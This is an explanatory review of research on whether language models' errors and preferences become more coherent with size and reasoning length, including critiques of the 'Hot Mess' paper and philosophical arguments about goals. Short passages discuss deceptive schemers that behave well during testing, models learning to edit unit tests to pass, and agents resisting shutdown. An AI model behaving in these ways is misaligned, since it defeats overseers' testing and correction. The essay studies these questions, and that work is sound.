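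The small model's estimates average 10.6 metres and typically fall about half a metre either side of that. The larger model's average 10.2 metres and typically fall about a quarter of a metre either side. The larger model has less bias and less variance, and its mean squared error is a sixth as large, but it scores as less coherent. Its squared bias is a ninth of the small model's, while its variance is a quarter. Error-incoherence rises whenever squared bias shrinks by a larger factor than variance, however small both become.

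### From walls to multiple-choice questions and code

Multiple-choice answers are letters, which can't be averaged the way numbers can. The team therefore treats each answer as a list of probabilities, which can be averaged across runs. For example, a reply of "A" becomes a probability of 1 for A and 0 for the other options.

Suppose the right answer is A, and a model replies A in 24 of 30 runs and C in the other six. Its average list is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for C. The squared bias is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, the variance is 0.32, and the total is 0.40. The error-incoherence is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8, the same as the model's accuracy on the question. The two are equal whenever a model's answers are split between the right answer and a single wrong one. If a share e of the answers are wrong, the squared bias is 2e² and the variance is 2e(1 − e), so the variance makes up 1 − e of the total.

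For coding, the team used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. If a test passes in a share p of the runs, its squared bias is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p), and its error-incoherence is p. Across many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again. For example, suppose one test fails in all ten runs and another fails in five, for 15 failures in total. The first test's ten failures would never become passes and the second test's five would do so half the time, so the error-incoherence is 2.5 / 15, or about 0.17.

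The main figures for multiple-choice questions use a different scoring rule, cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The penalty is 0.69 for a run that gives the right answer a probability of 50%, and 4.6 for one that gives it 1%. A probability of zero would make the penalty infinite, so the team replaces zero with a tiny number, which gives a penalty of about 28. A few overconfident runs can therefore dominate the result, but this is less of a concern because the squared measure gave the same general patterns.

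The team ran each multiple-choice question 30 times, collecting three answers with each of ten different sets of solved examples. The questions came from GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, and from MMLU, where the team took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. For the main results, the commercial models gave a probability for every option instead of one letter, so that their answers could reflect uncertainty.

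The experiments also included questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off, and small models trained from scratch to imitate an optimizer. The table gives the direction of each result.

| Change | Setting | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | All four kinds of task | Rises |
| Larger model | Easiest multiple-choice questions | Falls |
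| Larger model | Hardest multiple-choice questions | Mostly rises, but not for Llama 3 on MMLU |
| Larger model | Imitating an optimizer | Rises |
| Larger reasoning budget | GPQA | Falls slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several answers | GPQA, o4-mini only | Falls |

### Longer reasoning and more actions

The team sorted questions by how many tokens a model used to reason about them. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions a model took. Squared bias and variance both grew with length, but variance grew faster.

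One commenter on LessWrong thought this was trivially true because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are random, but mistakes on hard questions need not be random. A model may give the same plausible wrong answer on every run, in which case its error-incoherence on that question is 0 even though it is never correct.

The evidence is weakest for the safety questions. In the multiple-choice version, Hägele and colleagues plotted only the question sets that showed a noticeable trend, so the plots don't show how often there was none. They did plot every set in an open-ended version, where the model answered in its own words. These answers have no agreed target, so the team converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far the 30 answers were from their average. This spread grew with longer reasoning, with a few exceptions, but it also includes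 differences in wording between answers that make the same point. In the study's most striking example, Sonnet 4 alternated between two answers on almost every run when asked about being disconnected. The team chose this question because it had one of the highest variances.

Models may reason longer on harder questions. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the team split the runs on each question at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was almost the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs. SWE-bench runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

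A model can be equally accurate in two sets of runs but differ in error-incoherence. Suppose a benchmark has two questions. In short runs, the model always gets the first right and the second wrong. In long runs, it gets each right half the time. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short runs and 0.5 for the long ones.

Splitting the runs leaves about 15 in each half, fewer than the roughly 30 at which the team found that its estimates stabilize. With 15 runs, the variance is about 7% too low on the squared measure, but this affects both halves equally, so it can't explain the gap.

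Another LessWrong critic accepted the correlation but not the team's conclusion. The critic argued that a short argument may support only one or two of the four options, while a longer one can make others look plausible. In a probability question, for example, the quick argument may lead everyone to the same tempting answer, while more elaborate arguments may lead to three different ones. Answers from long runs would then vary because of how the question works, whatever model was answering it. The critic concluded that the experiments can't support a claim about the models, because the structure of the questions explains the data equally well.

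Commercial models have a reasoning budget, a setting that controls how long the model may think. In another experiment by the same team, raising it improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Deliberately making a model think longer therefore does not make its answers much less consistent, if at all. Long reasoning may instead be a sign of uncertainty, since a model uncertain between two answers would probably both take longer and answer inconsistently.

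If uncertainty is the cause, the finding is still useful, but it would apply to tasks on which a model is uncertain, not to every long task. Renaming a variable in a thousand files takes many actions, but a model that can do it in one file can probably do it in all of them.

Part of the trend on coding tasks also has a mechanical explanation. The team stopped each run after 250 messages or an hour and counted the problem as unsolved. Problems that take close to the limit will be finished on some attempts and not on others, which adds variance to the problems that take the most actions. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

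### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To test the effect of size, the team used the Qwen3 family and grouped questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter version reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group. Squared bias shrank at a similar rate in each group, but variance shrank quickly on the easy questions and slowly on the hardest. Larger models were therefore more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones.

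One possible explanation is that, as models improve, they go from never answering a given question correctly, to sometimes, to always. The question adds only bias to a small model's error, mostly variance to a middle-sized model's error once that model is right more than half the time, and nothing to a large model's error. On hard questions, larger models go from never being right to sometimes being right, so error-incoherence rises. On easy questions, they go from sometimes to always, and the errors that remain are the ones they make consistently. On this account, a larger model's incoherence on hard questions is a sign of partial success, and it should fall again when a still larger model masters those questions. The study can't confirm this, because it fits one slope to each group.

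The team assumes that the answer keys contain no mistakes. This assumption may also matter on easy questions, because a large model that reliably answers correctly would appear to make a systematic error wherever the key is wrong. As models make fewer real errors, faulty keys would account for a larger share of the measured errors.

Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 showed similar patterns, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions. On GPQA, these two families sometimes gave answers that the team's software couldn't read, and the software then assigned each option 25%. A small model that failed this way on every run would have no variance and so appear perfectly consistent, which would make larger models that answered in the right format seem less coherent. Qwen3 did not have this problem, so its results are the most reliable.

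In a LessWrong post from 4 February, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) drew a different conclusion from the same plots. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the fifth. RobertM thought that the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise, and that the abstract was wrong to stress that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased with size.

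A member of the team replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets, since incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three settings and only the multiple-choice questions give mixed results. But those two settings are the 2023 survey of people's impressions and the tiny models that imitate an optimizer, and neither compares the errors of small and large language models. The evidence from that comparison is mixed, which fits the reply's more modest summary that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors on a fixed task more coherent.

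### Training small models to imitate an optimizer

The clearest effect of size came from models that don't process language. The team tested whether a model learns to aim at the right target before it learns to pursue it reliably. They wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl by repeatedly taking small steps downhill. The bowl curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes the path to the bottom harder to follow.

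They recorded 20,000 of these descents, each 4,096 steps long, and trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict the next step from the current position. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and they wrote the numbers digit by digit, as a language model writes words. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and the team measured how far from the bottom it ended up.

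Error-incoherence increased with the number of steps in every model. Larger models followed the true path for longer and finished closer to the minimum, but their squared bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of their remaining error. The smaller models left the path early and stalled, which limited how much their results could vary. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective before they become reliable at reaching it.

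In this experiment, variance comes from the different starting points rather than from repeated runs, because the models ran at temperature 0 and two runs from the same starting point would be identical. This can make a consistent mistake look random. Suppose the starting points lie evenly around the bottom and a model always stops halfway there. Its final points will also lie evenly around the bottom, so their average will be the bottom. The bias is then 0, and all the error counts as variance.

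RobertM objected that the experiment provides no evidence about misaligned goals, because the small models' bias comes from a lack of ability. A model that misses the bottom of the bowl because it can't do the arithmetic isn't pursuing a different goal. Another commenter thought the result was still some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at pursuing targets in general. But it can support that claim only for targets that the training data specify perfectly, as they did here, where every recorded step led to the true bottom. Developers rarely have such data for what they want a language model to do.

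### What makes errors more consistent

Averaging several answers (ensembling) reduces error-incoherence most reliably. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and combined them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, and squared bias did not change. If the larger model in the wall example averaged four estimates, its variance would fall from 0.06 to 0.015, its total error from 0.10 to 0.055, and its error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.27. With 32 estimates, error-incoherence would be about 0.04.

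By averaging more attempts, a developer can make a system's errors as consistent as they like without changing what the model has learned. The errors that remain are the ones it repeats. However, averaging works only when a system can make several attempts before any of them takes effect. An AI agent that has deleted a database can't average that action with four others. According to the paper, this limits the method for real-world agents.

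Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger reasoning budgets help for a similar reason, by giving the model more room to notice and correct mistakes. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, since the word often comes before a correction. On GPQA, the count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence. On MMLU, errors were more incoherent when the reasoning contained more uses of "Wait", which might reflect needless second-guessing. They did not pursue the question further.

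### The everyday meaning of "incoherent"

RobertM mainly objects that the study defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, then draws conclusions as if it meant disorganized behaviour. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an incoherence score close to 1, the maximum, because nearly all its error is variance. But it would rarely make a mistake, and its high score gives little reason to think it couldn't carry out a plan. A broken program that returns the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, because its answers don't vary.

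The team accepted part of this. One member wrote that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study does not measure how few errors a model makes, or whether its errors within one conversation follow a pattern. In another reply, a team member agreed about the broken program but defended the measure for the nearly perfect model. If that model sometimes pursued a goal that nobody trained it to pursue, the goal would differ between runs, which is less dangerous than many copies pursuing the same goal.

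This defence has some merit, but it assumes that the test would reveal a wrong goal. A model with a hidden aim has no reason to get a chemistry question wrong. RobertM also complained that the study leaves out deceptive schemers, models that behave well during testing so that they can pursue a different aim later. The reply was that such a model would consistently reach an outcome nobody wants, so its failures would count as bias. That is true once the model acts on its aim, but during the test it would make only ordinary mistakes, which could be as random as any other model's.

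One commenter made a stronger case for the study's relevance. Many people who worry about AI expect a model to become very good at reaching goals in general before its developers have given it the right one. Such a model would pursue the wrong goal competently, so its failures should repeat, and random failures are evidence against this expectation. The same commenter considered the evidence "extremely weak" for much more capable systems. It would be stronger if a wrong goal could affect the answers to the tasks, as it can to some extent on the safety questions.

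Hägele and colleagues describe a case in which their prediction could fail. Bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective or because that objective departs from what people intended. If a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests, for example, it may learn to edit the tests. As the model becomes more capable, its random errors and its departure from the training objective disappear, but it edits the tests more reliably than before. The team expects this second source of bias to dominate when the training objective is poor. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful problem of this kind, so the experiments do not show how errors change with model size when there is one.

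RobertM also disputed the team's theoretical argument that nobody should expect a language model to become an optimizer without considerable effort. The team treats a model as a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule. Among all such systems, those that optimize one fixed objective have "measure zero", a vanishingly small share. RobertM quoted Claude Opus 4.5's answer that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, and developers built them anyway. A member of the team replied that this was the point, because developers have to work for any interesting property. But AI companies are working hard on systems that pursue long tasks successfully, so the argument does not show that this property will arrive late.

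A more persuasive reply is that companies put great effort into reducing total error and hardly any into whether the remaining errors are random or systematic. A model can therefore complete longer tasks while random errors account for a growing share of its failures. In the experiments on model size, which kind of error shrinks faster depends on whether the questions are easy or hard.

### What the team revised

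Hägele and colleagues changed both the blog post and the paper after the criticism. In the conference abstract, they call the measure "incoherence" and write that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the later version, which cites research from March 2026, they use "error-incoherence" and write instead that the models' failures become more incoherent.

The team member who took responsibility for the blog post called parts of it sloppy and said the team had written it much more hastily than the paper. The original claimed that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence", which is a claim about the pursuit of goals. The edited post says only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. It also adds the limitation that the method needs tasks with clear targets and isn't very informative about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

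The revisions changed the vocabulary more than the conclusions. The revised paper still predicts that advanced systems will tend to fail in ways that serve no stable goal, and the edited post still contrasts incoherent errors with "systematic misalignment", although most of the measured systematic errors are wrong answers to exam questions. RobertM also made corrections to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. An early version claimed that coherence increased with model size in almost every experiment, but the post now claims only that it increased or stayed unchanged in most of them.

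### Later evidence

Two studies from later in 2026 measured how consistently models fail, though neither set out to test these findings. The results of *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) fit the link between reasoning and scattered errors. Language models answered tasks from a graduate economics exam in five rounds, some of them with a misleading detail added. The detail reduced accuracy by about the same amount whether or not a model had a reasoning mode. But models without one tended to give the same wrong answer in every round, while reasoning models' answers varied more. The difference was statistically clear but small, about 0.03 on the study's consistency score.

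By contrast, models' failures on a visual task in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) were mostly systematic. Six models that accept images had to follow coloured paths through a tangle and report the order of eight colours. Each model ran three times on the same 300 images. A model's runs largely agreed on which images it got right, with agreement scores of 0.64 to 0.96, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, although a great many wrong sequences were possible. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both newer than those in the 2025 experiments.

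A task that requires many steps can therefore still produce repeated mistakes, perhaps because the models fail to see where the paths cross and reasoning doesn't correct that. The two studies measured consistency in different ways and did not split errors into bias and variance. Neither compared model sizes within one family, so there seems to be no direct replication of the results on size.

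## Where the studies agree and where they conflict

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the answers collected by Hägele and colleagues, and also looked for contradictions between runs in newer models. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, changed models' training but not their size, and measured the effect on their preferences. The table lists these results beside the earlier ones.

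| Study | What it measured | What counted as coherent | Stand-in for size | Newest models | Coherence as size rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Stated choices among 500 outcomes | Few cycles, good fit to one utility function | MMLU accuracy | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | Rises |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Stated choices between graded versions and fixed statements | A better version never wins less often | Three versions of GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | No steady trend |
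| Buchanan and Foster | Choices between hypothetical portfolios | Few cycles, better portfolio preferred | Parameters | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 | Near the ceiling throughout |
| Wang and colleagues | Choices between tasks that the model then performs | Few cycles | Intelligence Index | GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rises for questions, unclear for work tasks |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Stated choices in five settings | Same ranking in every setting | None | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No clear trend |
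| Chawla and colleagues | Repeated choices about jokes, dilemmas and facts | One noisy ranking explains the choices | None | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B | Not tested |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Writing quality for preferred outcomes | Utilities predict other choices | None | GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 | Not tested |
| Slama and colleagues | Advice, refusals and task scores | Behaviour follows the ranking | None | Unnamed | Not tested |
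| Sohl-Dickstein | Raters' impressions | Behaviour seems to serve consistent goals | Rated intelligence | Models from early 2023 or before | Falls |
| Hägele and colleagues | Errors on tasks with known answers | The model repeats the same error | Parameters | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | Rises on easy questions, mostly falls on the hardest |
| Graham and colleagues, reanalysis | The same multiple-choice answers | Runs agree, whether right or wrong | Parameters | Qwen3 | Rises |
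| Graham and colleagues, new questions | Answers to 175 clear questions | No two answers contradict each other | None | Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 | Not tested |
| Nutter and colleagues | Stated choices among 500 items | Strong fitted preferences | Parameters | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No order by size |

Coherence rises with model size most clearly when researchers offer widely different options to models from many companies. *Do bots feel bad?*, a 2026 review of research on whether models have anything like good and bad feelings, reports that Ren and colleagues also found more coherent utilities in larger models when they fitted utilities to models' choices about transcripts of interactions.

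Larger models also judge moral dilemmas more like people do. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, with human answers to dilemmas about a runaway car. On average, models with ten times as many parameters gave answers about 21% closer to the human ones. The study measured agreement with people rather than consistency within a model, but the result fits the idea that larger models rank outcomes more consistently because they have learned better how people rank them.

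The results are weaker when researchers vary how much is at stake. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had eight models play a game in which earning the most points brought a penalty, such as being shut down. Choices varied with the intensity of the scenario in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario. Some of the other 25 may still be coherent, because a model with coherent preferences could accept the penalty at every intensity tested, or at none.

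Ajayi and colleagues argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices shows little, since philosophers have pointed out that such fits are easy to obtain. That goes too far for *Utility Engineering*, where the fit failed for a simulated coin flipper. Ajayi and colleagues' own measures are also related. Across the 16 combinations of model and mode, strict monotonicity had a correlation of 0.81 with how well the ladder step and comparison statement predicted held-out choices.

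### Few cycles and many reversals in the same model

A model with a perfect ranking could show almost no cycles on a varied list of outcomes but frequent reversals on a finely graded one. The Thurstonian formula measures the distance between two options in units of the combined spread of their utilities. The model picks the better option Φ(3), or 99.9%, of the time when the two are 3 units apart, but only Φ(0.2), or 58%, of the time when they are 0.2 units apart.

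Suppose option A is 0.2 units better than B, and B is 0.2 units better than C. A is then 0.4 units better than C and beats it 66% of the time. If the model answers each question once, the probability of a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.58 × 0.58 × 0.34, or about 11.5%. The probability of the reverse circle is 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.66, also about 11.5%. The total probability of a circle is therefore about 23%, close to the 25% for an agent that chooses at random.

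| Gap between neighbouring options | Better neighbour chosen | Chance of a cycle among three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 99.9% | About 2 in a million |
| 1 unit | 84% | 4% |
| 0.5 units | 69% | 16% |
| 0.2 units | 58% | 23% |

If 500 outcomes are evenly spaced over six units, two random ones are two units apart on average, and cycles are rare. If a ladder's steps are only 0.2 units apart and the comparison statement is exactly as good as step 4, the model's chance of choosing the ladder's version rises smoothly from 27% at step 1 to 73% at step 7. But if researchers collect 20 answers at each step, the observed win rate has about a one-in-four chance of dipping from each step to the next. Fewer than one curve in five would pass a strict monotonicity test, although the underlying ranking is perfect.

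Sampling noise doesn't explain everything. If a larger model's preferences were twice as strong, the chance of a dip at each step would fall to roughly one in eight, so larger models should do better on ladders too, but the standard GPT-5.4 did worse than the mini version.

It also can't explain why decisive choices still reversed when Ajayi and colleagues ran the ladders at temperature 0. For example, a model might strongly prefer step 5 to step 3 but prefer step 4 to step 5. In the Thurstonian model, decisive choices mean large gaps between options, and options that far apart should not change places. Temperature 0 can make a near tie look decisive, but it can't create the reversal.

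The model could still have a single ranking if the noise varies by pair of statements instead of by answer. Perhaps a phrase in step 5 makes the comparison statement look more attractive in all 20 repetitions. The answers would then all agree, but close steps could still change places. Researchers could test this by rewording both statements several times without changing their meaning. If the dips moved with the wording, the wording would be the likely cause, but if they stayed in place, they would more likely reflect the model's values.

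Chawla and colleagues found that intransitive choices persisted even when the prompt wording and order of options stayed the same, so variation in wording and order can't fully explain them. They favour the explanation that one model holds several rankings, but a bias tied to particular pairs of options would also fail their test. Some of their results are hard to explain by competing values. For example, their method needed nearly five rankings to describe how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of US cities. Patchy knowledge is a more natural explanation, and the method was also less reliable on simulated data with five rankings.

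### Consistent rankings and consistent errors

The two kinds of coherence can move in opposite directions because cycle probability is based on all of a model's choices, while error-incoherence is based only on its mistakes.

A trainee doctor who mistakes a rare rash for eczema every time makes perfectly consistent errors. If she recognizes the rash in half of her patients a year later, her errors will vary from one patient to the next. Over the same year, she may also become more consistent in deciding which patients to see first. She would then be better at both parts of her job, even though her errors had become less consistent.

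Graham and colleagues show how strongly this affects the hot mess results. In the tests on open-weight models, each run gives a single letter, so the main measure of error-incoherence is close to the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to a question, divided by the number of wrong answers.

Suppose a small model and a larger one each answer ten hard questions ten times. The small model gives its most common answer seven times in ten, and that answer is right on two questions. The larger model gives its most common answer eight times in ten, and that answer is right on eight questions. On the remaining questions, neither model ever gives the right answer.

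| | Answers that stray from the most common one | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 0.35 |
| Larger model | 20 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.56 |

The larger model changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is higher because most of the repeated errors are gone. The measure can also give extreme values on single questions. Using the released code, Graham and colleagues gave a score of 1.000, the maximum, to a model that answers correctly in eight runs out of nine. A model that gives the same wrong answer in eight runs and the right one in the ninth scored 0.125, and one that splits its answers evenly among three options scored 0.940.

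They then applied four other measures to the original data:

- how mixed a model's answers to a question are
- how often two runs disagree
- how often a run departs from the model's most common answer
- how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right

On GPQA and the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The comparison leaves out the sizes in between, so the measures may not fall steadily as models grow. Part of the improvement also comes from knowledge, since a model that has learned an answer will repeat it.

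In the reanalysis, larger models' answers to the same questions varied less, which agrees with the fall in preference cycles that Mazeika and colleagues reported. This counts against reading the hot mess results as evidence that larger models answer less consistently, but it doesn't refute the claim that scattered mistakes can make up a growing share of a model's errors.

### Training changes along with size

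Nutter and colleagues trained models to adopt a behaviour, such as promoting themselves, using invented documents that described it. They then repeated the 500-item forced-choice procedure and measured decisiveness, which is 0 if every fitted choice is 50–50 and 100 if every choice is certain. A score of 65 means the preferred option wins about 83% of the time on average.

They compared two ways of adding the documents. In direct training, they trained the finished chat model on them. In grafting, they trained the base model on them and added the resulting parameter changes to the chat model.

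| Model | Parameters | Original chat model | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

After direct training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was far less decisive than the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Decisiveness doesn't follow size among the original models either, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash's parameter count isn't directly comparable because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's scores after training also come from one behaviour and one training run, whereas the other models' scores average four behaviours.

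Nutter and colleagues suspect that direct training damages what a model learned in post-training (the stage that turns a base model into a chat model), including its coherence. If so, post-training contributes more to coherent preferences than Mazeika and colleagues suggest. But decisiveness measures the strength of preferences, and a model with weak preferences can still rank every option.

Graham and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared GPT-4.1 with versions trained on narrow data. They counted how many incompatible positions a model took when it answered the same question 20 times. The average was about 1.06 for standard commercial models and 2.4 for a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code. That version also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics, but other versions contradicted themselves more often without losing any ability. In versions trained on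 politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data returned contradictions to their original level.

Large and small models also differ in whether they can reason and whether they were distilled. The six highest-scoring models in the study of task choices could all reason, and distillation may explain why GPT-5.4 mini did better on the ladders than the standard version.

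Models from the same family are not independent data points, so Wang and colleagues checked their result on tedious tasks by removing one family at a time. The correlation was weakest, at 0.49, when they left out the Gemini models. They report no such check for preference cycles, though it would have been useful there.

### Tests closer to size alone

Hägele and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment on model size. They trained small transformers on the same optimization task, intending to vary only the number of parameters, but these models had no preferences to measure.

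*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' text, tested the open-weight Qwen3 models at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to measure how much their verdicts changed when the instructions were reworded. Stability did not rise steadily with size on any of the four kinds of judgment. On relevance, the middle model was the most stable, and the largest was slightly less stable than the smallest. However, the two smaller models more often failed to repeat their own verdicts reliably enough for the test to count, which favours the largest.

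Even within a family, a company may train its small models differently from its large ones. A direct test would train several sizes on the same text, give them all the same instruction training, and run the forced choices after each stage. No study seems to have done this for preferences. OLMo 3 allows part of this test because its developer provides checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. Nutter and colleagues used them to find out when an added belief does the least damage. Measuring preferences in the unmodified checkpoints would show whether a consistent ranking appears before or after instruction training, but not how size affects it.

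### Models from mid-2026

Graham and colleagues tested 16 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, both from the summer of 2026. Their questions have clear answers or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They chose such questions to rule out ambiguity and indifference, which can make even a coherent agent vary its answers. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted each set of 20 answers into incompatible positions.

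All 20 answers to a question were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The researchers also added irrelevant cues, such as a promised tip or a threat, to a separate set of 20 factual questions. Every commercial model gave answers that all took the same position on at least 17 of these.

By these figures, recent models rarely contradict themselves outright, but the test was deliberately lenient. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of where a model should be consistent largely matches what developers train for, which could favour commercial models. The test also includes no ranking of options, so the results can't show whether a model's preferences contain cycles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest model in these studies to go through the 500-item procedure, was about as decisive as a model a twentieth of its size.

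## Whether coherent choices reveal a system's goals

People usually predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, then looking for a strong move, rather than by studying its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance and defended it in a 1987 book of that name. Someone who takes this stance towards a system works out what it probably believes and wants, then predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants if the beliefs were true.

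Dennett contrasted this method with two others. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of nature to predict, for example, where a dropped stone will land. Someone taking the design stance assumes that a thing works as its maker intended, and so expects an alarm clock to ring at seven. Both are hard to apply to a good chess program, because it has too many parts to follow and its programmers don't know its next move.

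On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals if its behaviour can be predicted reliably by treating it as though it had them, which he calls taking the intentional stance. Taking this stance is justified when it predicts better than the alternatives. His example is a lectern in a lecture hall. Someone could claim that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but anyone who knows that furniture stays put would predict the same.

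By this standard, a language model has goals to the extent that assuming them improves predictions of what it does. Those predictions should be compared not just with random guessing but with a stronger rival explanation, that the model has learned which outcomes people usually call good and repeats their opinion when asked. Both explanations predict that it will rank a new species above an asteroid strike, but their predictions differ when the model has to do something about the outcome.

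### From coherence to goals

Many people who worry about advanced AI have argued that coherence leads to goals. An agent whose choices don't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some way and better off in none, like the collector who pays thirty cents to get her own stamp back. A sufficiently capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would act like an expected utility maximizer. It would then gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. If this is right, the rise in coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported is an early sign of danger.

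Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), accepts part of this. He expects an agent much smarter than people to look coherent to them, since it could notice any mistake that they could. But he denies that looking coherent makes an agent goal-directed, because a utility function exists for any behaviour whatever:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

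Here h is the history so far. The function gives the agent 1 at every step for doing what it does anyway, and less for doing anything else. Even a creature that twitches at random therefore maximizes it. The stamp collector does too, if she wanted exactly that series of trades. Similarly, people who fly to Paris and then pay to fly home are not victims of a money pump, because they wanted the visit.

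Nobody can write down a utility function for a creature that only twitches without already knowing each twitch, so the function can't be used to predict what the creature will do. Describing a lectern as having goals has the same problem.

This objection applies less to a forced-choice study, because the study fixes the options in advance. A function with a separate number for each of the 124,750 pairs in *Utility Engineering* could match any set of answers, but it could not predict the answer for an untested pair. The Thurstonian ranking has only one average utility per outcome and still predicts the answers for new pairs.

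Ajayi and colleagues also cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs (2014) for the point that utility functions are easy to construct. If a program always picks the longer description, for example, a fitted ranking would predict its answer to every new pair, but the program would do nothing to bring about the outcomes it picks. Any rule that scores options one at a time will produce choices that fit a ranking. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the real test is whether a set of values generalizes to new cases. They connect this to trust, because it is hard to cooperate with someone whose choice in one situation doesn't help predict the next.

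*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses a connection, because a system worth modelling as a maximizer will also seem goal-directed. This standard is close to Dennett's, and it excludes the twitching creature, for which the maximizer model is useless. It leaves open how much more useful the model must be than a simpler account, such as "picks the longer description".

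### Whether capable agents have to be coherent

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step of the argument, the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility or suffer avoidable losses. He examined the results cited as proof of this claim and concluded that no theorem establishes it.

Under the best known of these results, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximizer exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, means that someone who prefers a concert to a dinner should also prefer a 50% chance of the concert to a 50% chance of the dinner, if the gambles are otherwise the same. The fourth, continuity, means that someone who ranks the concert above the dinner and the dinner above an evening at home should prefer some gamble between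 the concert and the evening at home to the dinner, and should prefer the dinner to some other gamble between the two.

None of these conditions involves losses. People use money-pump arguments to show that an agent who violates one will lose something. These arguments rest on assumptions about how the agent trades. Thornley thinks one of these assumptions is probably false and uses completeness to explain why.

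Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to either one. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It may trade both to a dealer for the album, then trade the album back for the egg alone, because it has no preference between the options in either trade. It would then have the egg but have lost the dollar.

The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley argues that this rule protects against every money pump for completeness. He also shows that it never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it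 will face, and it can plan ahead. An agent like this can be highly capable without maximizing expected utility. The weakness in the argument for completeness matters for the other conditions too, because the careful money pumps that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson built for them in a 2022 book assume completeness.

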